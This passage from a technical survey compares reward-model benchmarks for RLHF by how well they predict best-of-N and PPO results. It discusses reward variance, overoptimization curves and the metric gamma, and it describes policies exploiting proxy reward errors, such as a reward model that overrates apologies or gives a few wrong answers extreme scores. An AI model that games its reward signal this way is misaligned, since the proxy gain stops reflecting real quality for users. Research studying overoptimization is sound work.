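| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6, 72.1 | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |
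| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0, 58.9 | 53.6, 53.0 | 59.5, 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

Changing the reward model's base from Tulu 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with identical data, improved the benchmark score and the best-of-16 result but lowered the PPO result by three to six points. This is surprising because the two models share the same pretrained model and differ only in later training. Reward models from a more distant family, such as Qwen, may do better or worse, but Malik and colleagues left them out because these models tokenize text differently from the policy, which makes PPO harder to set up.

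The cause of this lineage effect is unknown. The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among the starting policy's answers, so the problem must lie in how their scores steer training or in the new answers the policy produces during training. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. They advise developers to train a new reward model from their own model, using the data and settings of a top-scoring one.

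For each reward model, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy from some point in training) across several settings, which may have made the nine good policies look more alike. A policy that peaked at 60 and then collapsed would get the same result as one that stayed at 60.

### Older benchmarks on the same 17 models

Malik and colleagues also published the scores of these 17 reward models on earlier benchmarks. Two of those benchmarks use only pairs, as does the human-preference part of a third, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). The table gives the correlations calculated from the published scores. The "matched nine" are the good reward models that share the policy's lineage and prompts.

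| Benchmark | Best-of-16, all 17 | Best-of-16, without the 3 flipped | PPO, all 17 | PPO, without the 3 flipped | PPO, matched nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 (one against three) | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.72 | −0.72 | −0.26 |
| RewardBench (pairs) | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.10 |
| *RM-Bench* (pairs) | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.85 | −0.72 | −0.32 |
| PPE, human preference (pairs) | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.89 | −0.29 | 0.12 |
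| PPE, correctness | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.78 | −0.72 | −0.44 |

Every benchmark tracks best-of-16 sampling over the full set of models, and the pairs do so at least as well as RewardBench 2. RewardBench 2 also has a correlation of 0.72 with PPO, but this depends entirely on three deliberately bad models. Without them, all five correlations with PPO among the matched nine models are compatible with zero.

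The one-to-many format therefore explains little of RewardBench 2's correlation of 0.87. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because PPE's correctness part uses problems from MATH and IFEval (a test of instruction following), which are also among the seven tests in the best-of-16 check. But the overlap does not affect PPE's human-preference pairs, which have the highest correlations with best-of-16 in the table. With 14 models, a correlation of 0.65 has a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.88, so the ranking of the benchmarks could easily change.

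Malik and colleagues trained all 17 reward models themselves and did not aim for high RewardBench scores. That may be why RewardBench, the older benchmark, agrees so well with the results here. It has agreed much less well in checks on public reward models, whose developers could see its leaderboard.

### Policies ranked by human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran one of those checks in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, the study behind PPE. PPE has two parts. The human-preference part contains 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The correctness part has 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers: MMLU-Pro and GPQA (knowledge and science questions), MATH, MBPP-Plus (code) and IFEval.

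Each correctness prompt comes with 32 answers from a single model, so all the mistakes are natural and the writing style is about the same throughout. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right. For every K from 1 to 32, they drew K of the answers, had the reward model pick one, and checked whether it was correct. The resulting best-of-K curves can show a decline that a single accuracy figure would not. On MBPP-Plus, many curves rose and then fell, so past some K these reward models did worse when they had more answers to choose from.

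To see which measurements predict training results, Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer the reward model scored highest became the chosen answer, and another answer, picked at a random rank, became the rejected one. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on each reward model's pairs and put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, together with three unmodified Llama models. Visitors cast 12,190 votes.

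The table shows each policy's Arena score, with a margin of about 10 points either way, beside measurements of the reward model. The hard-prompt accuracy and best-of-K scores come from a companion post, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues.

| Reward model | Policy's Arena score | Accuracy on human votes, hard prompts | Accuracy on correctness pairs | Best-of-K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
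| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 66.6% | 69% | 65.0% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 64.6% | 62% | 57.9% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 62.1% | 60% | 57.3% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 59.1% | 64% | 59.7% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 60.6% | 61% | 56.7% |
| *No further training* | *1178* | | | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 62.4% | 61% | 56.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56.6% | 56% | 54.7% |
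| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 61.0% | 63% | 59.8% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 59.3% | 61% | 57.4% |

Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement over the untrained policy. Even the largest gap is small, since a 44-point lead on the Arena scale corresponds to winning about 56% of votes.

Frick and colleagues report that accuracy on individual human votes best predicted the Arena results, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by its weaker categories instead of its average. Their explanation is that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one domain. Accuracy on the correctness pairs and the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one) also predicted the results, though less well. How well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots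 had almost no correlation with the performance of the policy it produced. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, ranked the chatbots better than the other eight reward models did on hard prompts but had the lowest accuracy on individual votes.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results, which may be an effect of how the models were selected. Frick and colleagues picked only models near the top of RewardBench, where the remaining differences are small and may partly reflect how hard each developer worked to score well on it.

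PPE's own correlations need as much caution. A correlation of 0.77 across nine models has a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also looked at 74 combinations of measure and category, and each would have about a 0.8% chance of reaching 0.77 even if none had any predictive value. The correlations also depend heavily on the two Athene models, which four of the nine PPE authors had helped build. In the table above, the correlation between accuracy on hard prompts and the Arena score is 0.71 with those two models and 0.28 without them.

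The predictor and the outcome also both reflect the tastes of visitors to the same website. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, presumably a rule that favors longer answers, matched 59.8% of the votes on hard prompts, a higher share than three of the nine reward models did. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, their correlations with the human-preference part fell slightly, while those with the correctness part stayed the same.

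The results also apply only to DPO on a fixed set of answers. The reward model labels the answers once, before training, so training can't push the policy toward new answers that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model, and the near-zero correlation for PPE's human-preference pairs among the matched nine is consistent with this.

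### Pairs and longer lists from the same answers

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the two formats more directly, because it builds both from one collection of answers. Fourteen language models answered about 3,200 real user prompts from 49 kinds of situation, 37 about helpfulness and 12 about harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo listed the qualities a good answer to each prompt should have, then rated every answer on a five-point scale.

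The pairwise version pairs answers with different ratings, leaving out pairs that differ by 2.5 points or more as too easy. The best-of-N version measures one-to-many accuracy, comparing each winning answer with at least two losing ones. Scores in the best-of-N version are 17.5% lower on average and more spread out. On harmlessness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B score almost the same in the pairwise version (76.4% and 75.9%), but 51.8% and 60.3% in the best-of-N version.

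To check RMB, Zhou and colleagues had reward models pick the best of five answers and graded the picks on four outside tests, three of helpfulness and one of safety. They repeated this with answers from several policies, ranging from 6-billion-parameter models to Mistral Large, and with sets in which each answer came from a different small model. The reward models' rankings on RMB correlated positively with their rankings on these tests, across tests and policies. The correlations were generally higher for RMB's best-of-N version than for its pairwise version, and were poor for RewardBench.

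This supports the one-to-many format more than the comparison of 17 reward models does, since the prompts, answers and labels are the same in both versions. But the check covered only reward models that output scores, and RMB's main results list eight of those. With eight models, even a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. The labels are also noisy, as GPT-4 Turbo agreed with human annotators on only 75 to 78% of a sample of pairs. Comparing a winner with several losers averages out some of that noise, which could explain the one-to-many format's advantage even if the stricter rule itself adds nothing. Zhou and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning because they considered it too slow and unstable.

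### What a narrow range does to a correlation

A correlation depends on how much the reward models differ as well as on how good the benchmark is. Height predicts success at basketball in the general population but much less among professional players, who are all tall. If a group of reward models has a spread of benchmark scores that is only a fraction $u$ of the original spread, and nothing else changes, the correlation becomes

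$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

When benchmark scores have half the spread, a correlation of 0.87 falls to 0.66, and with a quarter of the spread it falls to 0.40. A developer choosing among the top reward models faces this problem because their scores are all similar.

The 17 reward models from the PPO check allow a test of the formula. Dropping the three flipped models reduces the spread of RewardBench 2 scores to 36% of its original value. For best-of-16, the formula predicts that this will lower the correlation from 0.91 to 0.63. The actual correlation is 0.65, so the smaller spread accounts for the whole drop.

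For PPO, the formula predicts a fall from 0.72 to 0.35, but the actual value is −0.72. The lineage effect explains most of that difference, because the five mismatched reward models scored high on the benchmark but produced poor policies. For the nine matched models, the formula predicts 0.32, which lies within the interval around the actual value of −0.26. There could therefore be a modest link between benchmark score and PPO result among good, matched reward models that nine runs are too few to detect.

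The problem is worse because the nine matched policies differ by at most 1.2 points, so chance differences between training runs could hide any true order. The policies in RewardMATH's PPO check also ended up close together. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than it predicted PPO results, even with a known gold reward.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

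Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the score gaps, which affects PPO but not best-of-N. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this through reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the answers a particular policy is likely to produce. When the variance is low, the reward model gives those answers nearly the same score, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from, even if the reward model ranks them all correctly.

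Suppose a policy gives a good answer 20% of the time, a fair one 50% and a poor one 30%, with gold rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Two imaginary reward models use a scale from −1 to 1:

| | Good | Fair | Poor | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 3 of 3 | 0.005 |
| Model B | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 2 of 3 | 0.344 |

Model A uses the rest of its scale for answers that this policy almost never gives. For the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number per answer, the gold reward at first rises at the rate

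$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(g(y)-\bar g\big)\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, $g$ and $r$ are its gold and proxy rewards, and the bars mark the policy's averages. This comes to 0.012 for Model A and 0.062 for Model B. The policy improves five times as fast with the less accurate model.

Under best-of-N sampling, the advantage reverses and Model A does better. Both models pick a good answer whenever the sample contains one, but if it contains only fair and poor answers, Model A picks a fair one and Model B picks a poor one. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, which is one reason to expect accuracy benchmarks to predict best-of-N results better than they predict PPO results.

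Multiplying all of Model A's scores by ten would remove the handicap in this example, so reward variances can be compared only after the tester has put the reward models on a common scale. Razin and colleagues did this in their experiments. Their main theorem is that the time needed for a given gain in reward grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum time tenfold. They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one, and that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy. The last two proofs use the simple kind of policy from the example, and all the theorems assume exact gradients, which real training can only estimate.

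The experiments used ArmoRM as the gold reward and a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's answers and answers from other models. They made a sixth by compressing the gold reward's scores without changing their order. They trained the policy with RLOO, a method similar to PPO that needs less compute and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of other answers to the same prompt.

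| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own answers in training | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the compressed gold reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers, which is the kind of accuracy a public benchmark measures. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. For about the first two passes, one trained reward model worked better than the uncompressed gold reward.

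The pattern of the reported rank correlations is consistent with a sample of six reward models, and with a sample that small, a correlation of 0.83 has an interval from 0.07 to 0.98. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rise together, so only the artificial sixth model separates the two. The advantage is also one of speed. With longer training, the gold reward levels off sooner under the inaccurate reward models and can fall.

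A second experiment used several starting policies and four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. Which reward model raised the gold reward most depended on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but because it was inaccurate, it did not raise the gold reward the most.

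Low variance could explain why the Llama-based reward models did so badly in the PPO runs with Tulu, since variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Malik and colleagues cite the theory but do not report the variance of their 17 models. A developer can measure it before a PPO run, without any training, by scoring several answers per prompt from the starting policy and putting the scores on a common scale.

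### Later work

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) goes further, arguing that ranking accuracy treats every disagreement with the gold reward as harmful, even though some errors barely affect what a policy learns and others may help it. In the example above, Model B's error concerns two answers that the policy is moving away from anyway. The paper's definition of accuracy allows any number of rejected answers, so the criticism applies to one-to-many benchmarks as much as to pairs.

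*Personalized RewardBench* reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly than those of other benchmarks with the results of both best-of-N sampling and PPO. It evaluates policies and reward models alike by how well they follow an individual user's preferences. This shared criterion may partly explain the higher correlation, just as the mathematics domain of RewardBench 2 better predicted results on mathematical tasks.

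Yang and colleagues trained policies with two of their multimodal reward models, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several answers to each prompt and compares them. The reward rose steadily with the joint version, which reads all the answers together, but training was unstable and often failed to converge with the version that scores each answer alone. The joint version built on Molmo2-4B, the base model for their main results, also did better on the benchmarks, averaging 64.8% against 54.0% in a direct comparison. The benchmark and training results agree here, but the gap of almost 11 points is far larger than the gaps between leading reward models, and the two versions differ in how they score answers as well as in accuracy.

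## Checking the benchmark against overoptimization

The checks in the previous section measure the result of optimization at one strength, such as best-of-16. Two reward models can do equally well at N = 16 and very differently at N = 1,000 if one of them overrates a kind of answer too rare to appear among sixteen samples. A tester can detect this by gradually raising the optimization strength and recording the gold reward at each level.

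### Plotting gold reward against KL divergence

For best-of-N sampling, the tester draws a large pool of answers to each prompt and scores them with the reward model. One pool serves for every N up to its size. If the pool has $M$ answers, sorted from the lowest proxy reward to the highest, and $g_i$ is the gold reward of the $i$th, the expected gold reward of the best of N is

$$\sum_{i=N}^{M} \frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}\; g_i$$

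because the $i$th answer wins when the other N − 1 come from the $i-1$ answers below it. Suppose a pool holds five answers to "What is 17 times 6?". The reward model puts a wrong answer first, the two correct ones second and third, and two wrong ones last. The chance of returning a correct answer is then 40% for N = 1, 50% for N = 2, 40% for N = 3, 20% for N = 4 and zero for N = 5. The reward model helps at first and then does harm, and the score of its favorite answer rises all the while.

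The horizontal axis shows how far optimization has moved the policy, measured as KL divergence. For best-of-N, the formula from the first section, $\log N - (N-1)/N$, gives 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 4.5 nats for N = 256. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is only an upper bound. If a policy answers "yes" and "no" equally often and the reward model prefers "yes", best-of-256 almost always returns "yes", so the true divergence is 0.69 nats, far below 4.5. The formula is accurate when the N samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice, as with most long answers, but it can be far too high for one-word or multiple-choice answers.

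For PPO, the tester saves the policy at intervals during training, samples answers from each saved copy, and uses them to estimate the gold reward and the divergence.

### The curves of 2022

These plots go back to Gao and colleagues, who used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on nine tenths of those labels. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward closely followed two formulas:

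$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ how soon it turns down. Under best-of-N the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Here is the curve for $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, values chosen only for illustration:

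| N | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

A tester who stopped at N = 256 would see a curve that levels off and would have no sign of the later fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. (The formula for reinforcement learning fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.)

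Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so optimization could go further before the gold reward fell. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to PPO did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early.

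Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. The gold reward again rose and then fell. Their best-of-N curves end at N = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many answers to 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an Nvidia A100. *GRAM* (2025), a paper on a generative reward model, also reports that in PPO with the older reward models it tested, the gold score began to fall early in training as the proxy score rose.

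### One number for a whole curve

These studies compared curves by eye. To correlate them with benchmark scores, Kim and colleagues needed one number per reward model, and they proposed one in a paper for the language-processing conference ACL in 2025. They had two policies write 1,024 answers to each problem in MATH500, let each of 14 reward models pick the best of N, and fitted the best-of-N formula from 2022 to the results. Their degree of overoptimization is

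$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ its largest value. The curve $f$ belongs to selection by the gold reward itself and $g$ to selection by the proxy. Both curves appear to show the gain in gold reward, since only then do the published values make sense. A proxy that achieves 60% of the possible gain at every N has a $\gamma$ of 0.4. Picking answers at random gives 1, and anything higher is worse than random.

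$\gamma$ ranged from 0.42 for Skywork's process reward model to 0.99 for the small OpenAssistant model when the gold reward was the share of correct final answers and the policy was MetaMATH-Mistral-7B. Even the best of the 14 reward models therefore missed about two fifths of the gain a perfect checker would have achieved.

Despite its name, $\gamma$ does not distinguish a curve that falls from one that never rises much. A reward model that levels off at half the possible gain can have the same $\gamma$ as one that reaches nearly all of it and then collapses, though a developer would want to treat the two differently. The OpenAssistant model has a $\gamma$ near 1 because its choices are hardly better than random.

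For the same reason, $\gamma$ is almost interchangeable with an ordinary best-of-N result. Across the 14 reward models, the $r^2$ calculated from the published values of $\gamma$ and the best-of-64 results on the same problems is 0.99. For the ten reward models with PPO results, $r^2$ is 0.75.

### Sixteen benchmark designs

Measuring $\gamma$ requires scoring more than 500,000 answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a small benchmark that predicts it. They built sixteen versions of the mathematics test and calculated the $r^2$ between each version's scores and $\gamma$. In the table, "rewritten" is GPT-4o's version of the human solution, and the mixed pool is the eleven language models also used for the one-against-nine format. The last column uses Llama 3 8B as the policy and Skywork's process reward model as the gold reward.

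| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Rule | $r^2$, MetaMATH policy, checked answers | $r^2$, Llama policy, gold model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One against one* | | | | |
| Human | Early GPT-4 | Win | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Human | Gemma 2 27B | Win | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Human | Qwen1.5-7B | Win | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Human | Mixed pool | Win | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Rewritten | Early GPT-4 | Win | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Rewritten | Gemma 2 27B | Win | 0.50 | 0.39 |
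| Rewritten | Qwen1.5-7B | Win | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Rewritten | Mixed pool | Win | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| *One against several* | | | | |
| Rewritten | One GPT-4o solution in 3 styles | Win all | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Rewritten | 3 from mixed pool | Win all | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rewritten | 9 from mixed pool | Win all | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Rewritten | 9 from mixed pool | Partial credit | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| *Three against three* | | | | |
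| One GPT-4o solution in 3 styles | One GPT-4o solution in 3 styles | Average of 9 pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| One GPT-4o solution in 3 styles | 3 from mixed pool | Average of 9 pairs | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 3 from mixed pool | 3 from mixed pool | All correct above all wrong | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 3 from mixed pool | 3 from mixed pool | Average of 9 pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |

Kim and colleagues draw three recommendations from these results. Correct and wrong solutions should differ as little as possible apart from correctness. A benchmark should compare several correct and wrong solutions per problem instead of a single pair. The solutions should come from many language models.

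The first recommendation has the strongest support. With human-written solutions, no tested source of wrong solutions gave a value above 0.33. The third recommendation is also well supported. When all the wrong solutions come from one model, the result depends on the model. With rewritten correct solutions, four sources gave values from 0.50 to 0.75, while the mixed pool gave 0.82. Another random draw from the mixed pool changed its value by only 0.001. Three restyled copies of one wrong solution gave 0.21, compared with 0.92 for three different wrong solutions, because the copies all contain the same mistake.

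Most of the benefit of the second recommendation comes from using three wrong solutions instead of one, which raises the value from 0.82 to 0.92. Adding six more raises it by only 0.02. The gains are larger with the Llama policy, where the value rises from 0.60 to 0.74 with three wrong solutions and to 0.81 with nine. Differences of a few hundredths are not meaningful with only 14 reward models, so three varied wrong solutions may be enough.

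To see whether the recommendations hold outside mathematics, Kim and colleagues built three-against-three tests for code and safety and compared nine reward models in best-of-16 sampling. In code, their test predicted the results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. In safety, their test's $r^2$ was not significant, but its rank correlation was above 0.6, while RM-Bench's was strongly negative. With nine models, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.9, so the safety result is only weak evidence.

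### The warning about a perfect fit

The designs that best predict $\gamma$ are not the best at predicting PPO results. Kim and colleagues report that one design reached an $r^2$ above 0.83 with PPO, while another that fits $\gamma$ more closely reached 0.74. They compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. They advise builders to use the degree of overoptimization as a monitoring tool.

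The published scores reproduce the $r^2$ values for the last two designs in the table, which use the same answers but different scoring rules. Requiring all correct solutions to rank above all wrong ones gives 0.74, and averaging the nine pairs gives 0.83. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO needs a steady learning signal more than a strict order. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. With ten reward models, the interval for an $r^2$ of 0.74 runs from 0.26 to 0.93, and the PPO results span only about four percentage points. With the Llama policy and nine reward models, the calculated values for the two rules are 0.78 and 0.82.

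The warning makes sense even without these figures, because $\gamma$ comes from best-of-N sampling on one set of problems. A benchmark tuned to match $\gamma$ therefore becomes a benchmark for best-of-N on those problems. The lineage effect described in the previous section shows how much other factors can matter in PPO.

### What accuracy can reveal in the simplest case

Wen and colleagues worked out how much one can infer about overoptimization from a benchmark's accuracy alone when the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent error, both normally distributed. They express accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically. The integral also has a closed form, which is not in their paper and was worked out for this report.

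Take two random answers to the same prompt. Let $U$ be the difference between their gold rewards and $W$ the difference between their errors, each divided by its standard deviation. The proxy orders the answers by the sign of $\rho U + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,W$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and gold reward. Since $U$ and $W$ are independent and standard normal, the point $(U, W)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Proxy and gold disagree only if it falls into one of two opposite wedges, each with the angle $\arccos\rho$. The accuracy is therefore

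$$p = 1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The square of $\rho$ is Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)), which the first section gave as the share of any gain in proxy reward that is real. Solving for it gives $\rho^2 = \sin^2\big(\pi(p - \tfrac12)\big)$:

| Accuracy on random pairs | Share of proxy gain that is real | Gain compared with optimizing the gold reward |
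|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
| 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 95% | 98% | 99% |

The last column is $\rho$. In best-of-N sampling, such a proxy achieves a fraction $\rho$ of the possible gain at every N, so its $\gamma$ is $1 - \rho$. Its gold reward never falls as N grows, and higher accuracy always means a better result.

The accuracy in the table is for random pairs of the policy's own answers, but most benchmarks use easier pairs. The imaginary reward model from the second section got 98% of pairs right when one answer was better by 3 units. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the same model gets only 75% of random pairs right, and half of its proxy gain is real. A reader who put 98% into the formula would conclude that more than 99% of the gain is real.

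### Equal accuracy and different collapse

Wen and colleagues compared this prediction with the ten reward models described earlier, which took turns as the gold reward, in best-of-N sampling with N up to 1,280. Many combinations of proxy and gold lay near the predicted curve, but some were far from it. With the model trained on clean labels as the gold reward, the gold score hardly fell as N grew. With the model trained on 15% flipped labels as gold, it fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies. Combinations with similar accuracy thus ended differently, and the paper concludes that accuracy alone can fail to reveal overoptimization. (They calculated the divergence with logarithms to base 2, so their curves extend further to the right than they would in nats.)

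Independent normal errors can't produce a fall in quality. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, extend this to a wider class of light-tailed errors. They prove that, if quality is bounded and the error is independent of it, best-of-N approaches the best possible quality with normal errors, plateaus with exponential-tailed errors, and eventually returns to the starting average with heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of heavy tails, which leaves their other explanation for a fall, that errors depend on the answer.

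One simple kind of dependence is enough. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-N can end up below random selection, even with normal errors, if the errors vary most on bad answers. Consider two imaginary reward models and a policy that is right half the time. Both models rank a correct answer above a wrong one in 90% of pairs. For the first, the scores of correct and wrong answers have the same spread. For the second, the scores of wrong answers spread three times as widely. These are the calculated chances of returning a correct answer:

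| | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spread | 50% | 85% | 97% | over 99% |
| Wider spread for wrong answers | 50% | 80% | 73% | 18% |

The second model usually gives wrong answers low scores, but it gives a few of them extremely high scores, and best-of-256 selects those. In one of the simulations by Gui and colleagues, best-of-N performance declined even though the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

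The data of Wen and colleagues show another limitation of accuracy. If two reward models agree on 80% of pairs, accuracy is 80% whichever one is the gold reward, but the result of optimization changes when they swap roles. No measure that treats proxy and gold alike can capture this difference. Suppose Model X gives its highest score to a rare kind of answer that Model Y scores lowest, and the two agree on everything else. Optimizing X gives a very bad result by Y's standard, because the rare answer wins whenever it appears. Optimizing Y loses little by X's standard, because the only change is that the next-best answer is selected instead of the rare one.

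### What a test set can guarantee

Wen and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Fluri and colleagues (2024), who state the general problem in their subtitle: "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". Regret can still be high because optimization can move the policy to answers that rarely appear in the training data.

Gui and colleagues put a number on this for best-of-N. Suppose two reward models are equally good except on the share $\delta$ of answers that they score highest. Their best-of-N results can then differ by at most

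$$(\text{best quality} - \text{worst quality}) \times \big(1 - (1-\delta)^N\big)$$

If $\delta$ is one in a thousand, the factor on the right is 1.6% for N = 16, 23% for N = 256 and 64% for N = 1,024. Pairwise accuracy on random answers would change by at most about 0.2 points, too little for any existing benchmark to detect. So a curve that rises up to N = 256 is not guaranteed to keep rising up to N = 10,000.

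However, the worst case may be uncommon. Gui and colleagues tested real reward models on the correctness part of PPE, where answers can be checked, with 32 answers per prompt. They found few failures, all in code. In a separate test, four reward models scored 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics sets, and no curve fell significantly when the models were given both question and answer. When one of them scored MATH500 solutions without the questions, its results peaked at N = 4 and then dropped by 6 points.

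Gui and colleagues also propose a measure that compares the quality of only the top-scored answers with the average for the prompt. A negative value signals that a larger N will do harm. On held-out data, this measure and ordinary ranking accuracy predicted about equally well where a cap on N would help, but the measure also indicates which values of N are risky.

### Where the overrated answers come from

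Some errors come from the training data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. In the training pairs, an apology may well accompany a good answer, such as a polite refusal of a dangerous request, but a policy under optimization can add an apology to any answer. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in their curves to errors of this type, in which a feature that indicates quality in the training data stops doing so when the policy produces much more of it.

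Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace overoptimization mainly to hidden states that vary too much in size in ordinary reward models. A hidden state is the long list of numbers a reward model produces for an answer, and the model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. If one answer's hidden state is much larger overall than another's, its score can be extreme even though the pattern of numbers is similar. The Bradley-Terry loss does little to prevent this, because it keeps decreasing as the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers widens. Hong and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the sum of the scores in each training batch towards zero, which restrains unusually large scores.

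Reward models trained this way performed better on unfamiliar inputs in four tests. In reinforcement learning with RLOO, they produced a policy whose answers were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. These results support the explanation but don't prove that size is the main source, since penalizing extreme scores should help whatever causes them.

Experiments by Coste and colleagues suggest a third source, chance. They trained five copies of a proxy on identical data, changing only the random seed, and used the lowest of the five scores. This removed overoptimization in best-of-N sampling up to N = 12,500, but in PPO it did so only when combined with a small KL penalty. Averaging the five scores was not enough when a quarter of the labels were wrong, because one very high score can still raise the average. Taking the lowest score would not have helped if all five copies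 had overrated the same answers, so much of the overrating must be peculiar to each copy. A benchmark with a fixed set of answers is therefore unlikely to contain the ones that a particular copy overrates.

### When the gold reward is another model

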